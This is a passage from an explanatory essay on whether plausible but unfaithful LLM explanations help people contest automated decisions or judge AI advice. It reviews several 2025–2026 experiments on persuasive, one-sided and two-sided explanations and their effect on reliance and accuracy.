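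This ruling combines points from both sides of the double-standard debate. Zerilli and colleagues are right that she doesn't need the whole mechanism, though a plausible explanation isn't enough, as their critics say. The ruling also helps people contest decisions, because if the company tells her that an old unpaid bill made the difference, she can show that she paid it. She still can't check that the bill really mattered, so the right depends on whether someone with access to the software can test the company's claim.

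### Do plausible explanations help people decide?

People also use explanations to decide whether to follow a machine's advice. Explanations that are plausible but not faithful could still be useful for this, provided they sound less convincing when the advice is wrong. Several experiments published in 2026 tested whether they do.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to make judgments such as whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw predictions by GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. Some saw only the prediction, and others also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations did not reliably change how often people were right. People followed the predictions more often when they came with a neutral explanation, but further analysis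 suggested that much of the increase came from following wrong predictions. The extremely persuasive style had less effect, perhaps because people found it unconvincing.

*The Narrative AI Advantage?*, a working paper by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), describes a field experiment on a more realistic task, screening early-stage innovations. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 experts and 156 non-expert screeners evaluated 48 entries to a competition on health equity. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports on a later paper about what appear to be the same 228 people. Recommendations without reasons improved their decisions. Adding written explanations made people follow the recommendations more often but did not improve their decisions. They became especially likely to follow advice to reject an entry, even when an independent panel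 of experts would have kept it. The panel is a reasonable standard, though it may have been wrong about some of these entries.

Other results are less negative. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that people followed correct advice 74.6% of the time with explanations, up from 69.9% without them. They overrode wrong advice slightly less often, 37.7% of the time compared with 40.0%, but that difference could easily be chance. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad. People would also follow more of the correct advice if they had only become a little more willing to agree.

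One remedy is to give people arguments both for and against an answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed high-school graduates answers to hard science and maths problems, half of them wrong, and paid them for correctly judging which were right. Those who saw only the answer judged correctly 53.8% of the time. A one-sided explanation raised this to 58.3%, and arguments for and against the answer raised it to 60.4%. The reported accuracy figures suggest that people accepted about 53% of the wrong answers without an explanation, 58% with a one-sided explanation and 47% with both sides.

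This is what Sarkar would hope for, but each group had only 25 people, who judged four wrong answers each, so the difference between 53% and 47% amounts to about six answers. Palod and colleagues also say that one-sided explanations increased false trust compared with no explanation. But on their own measure, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, the group without explanations did worst, at 47.3% against 43.9% for the group with one-sided explanations. One-sided explanations led people to accept more right and more wrong answers, but most of the extra ones were right.

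Explanations may also make it harder to notice when a system is working badly. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) fed misleading data to a program that forecasts electricity use, then asked language models to judge whether its forecasts were reliable. The models spotted 30% of the unreliable forecasts when they had no written explanation and only 15% when they had one. The experiment doesn't show that people would make the same mistake.

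Explanations helped most clearly in a task where people could check them. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) first gave 27 people visual puzzles in which they had to work out a missing panel. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Adding an explanation raised their confidence, but their accuracy stayed about the same, at 48.8%. But when 80 other people answered questions from the American law school admission test, those who saw an AI's explanation were right 72.5% of the time, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only its answer. They followed more of the AI's correct answers and corrected more of its mistakes, though they still corrected fewer than half of those mistakes.

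The groups in that study had only 20 people each, but the difference is large and makes sense. Someone answering a logic question can check each step of an argument against the text, so she can use a good argument and reject a bad one without knowing how the AI reached its answer. Ana can't check "your income is too low" this way, because the agency has the software and records that would show whether it is true.
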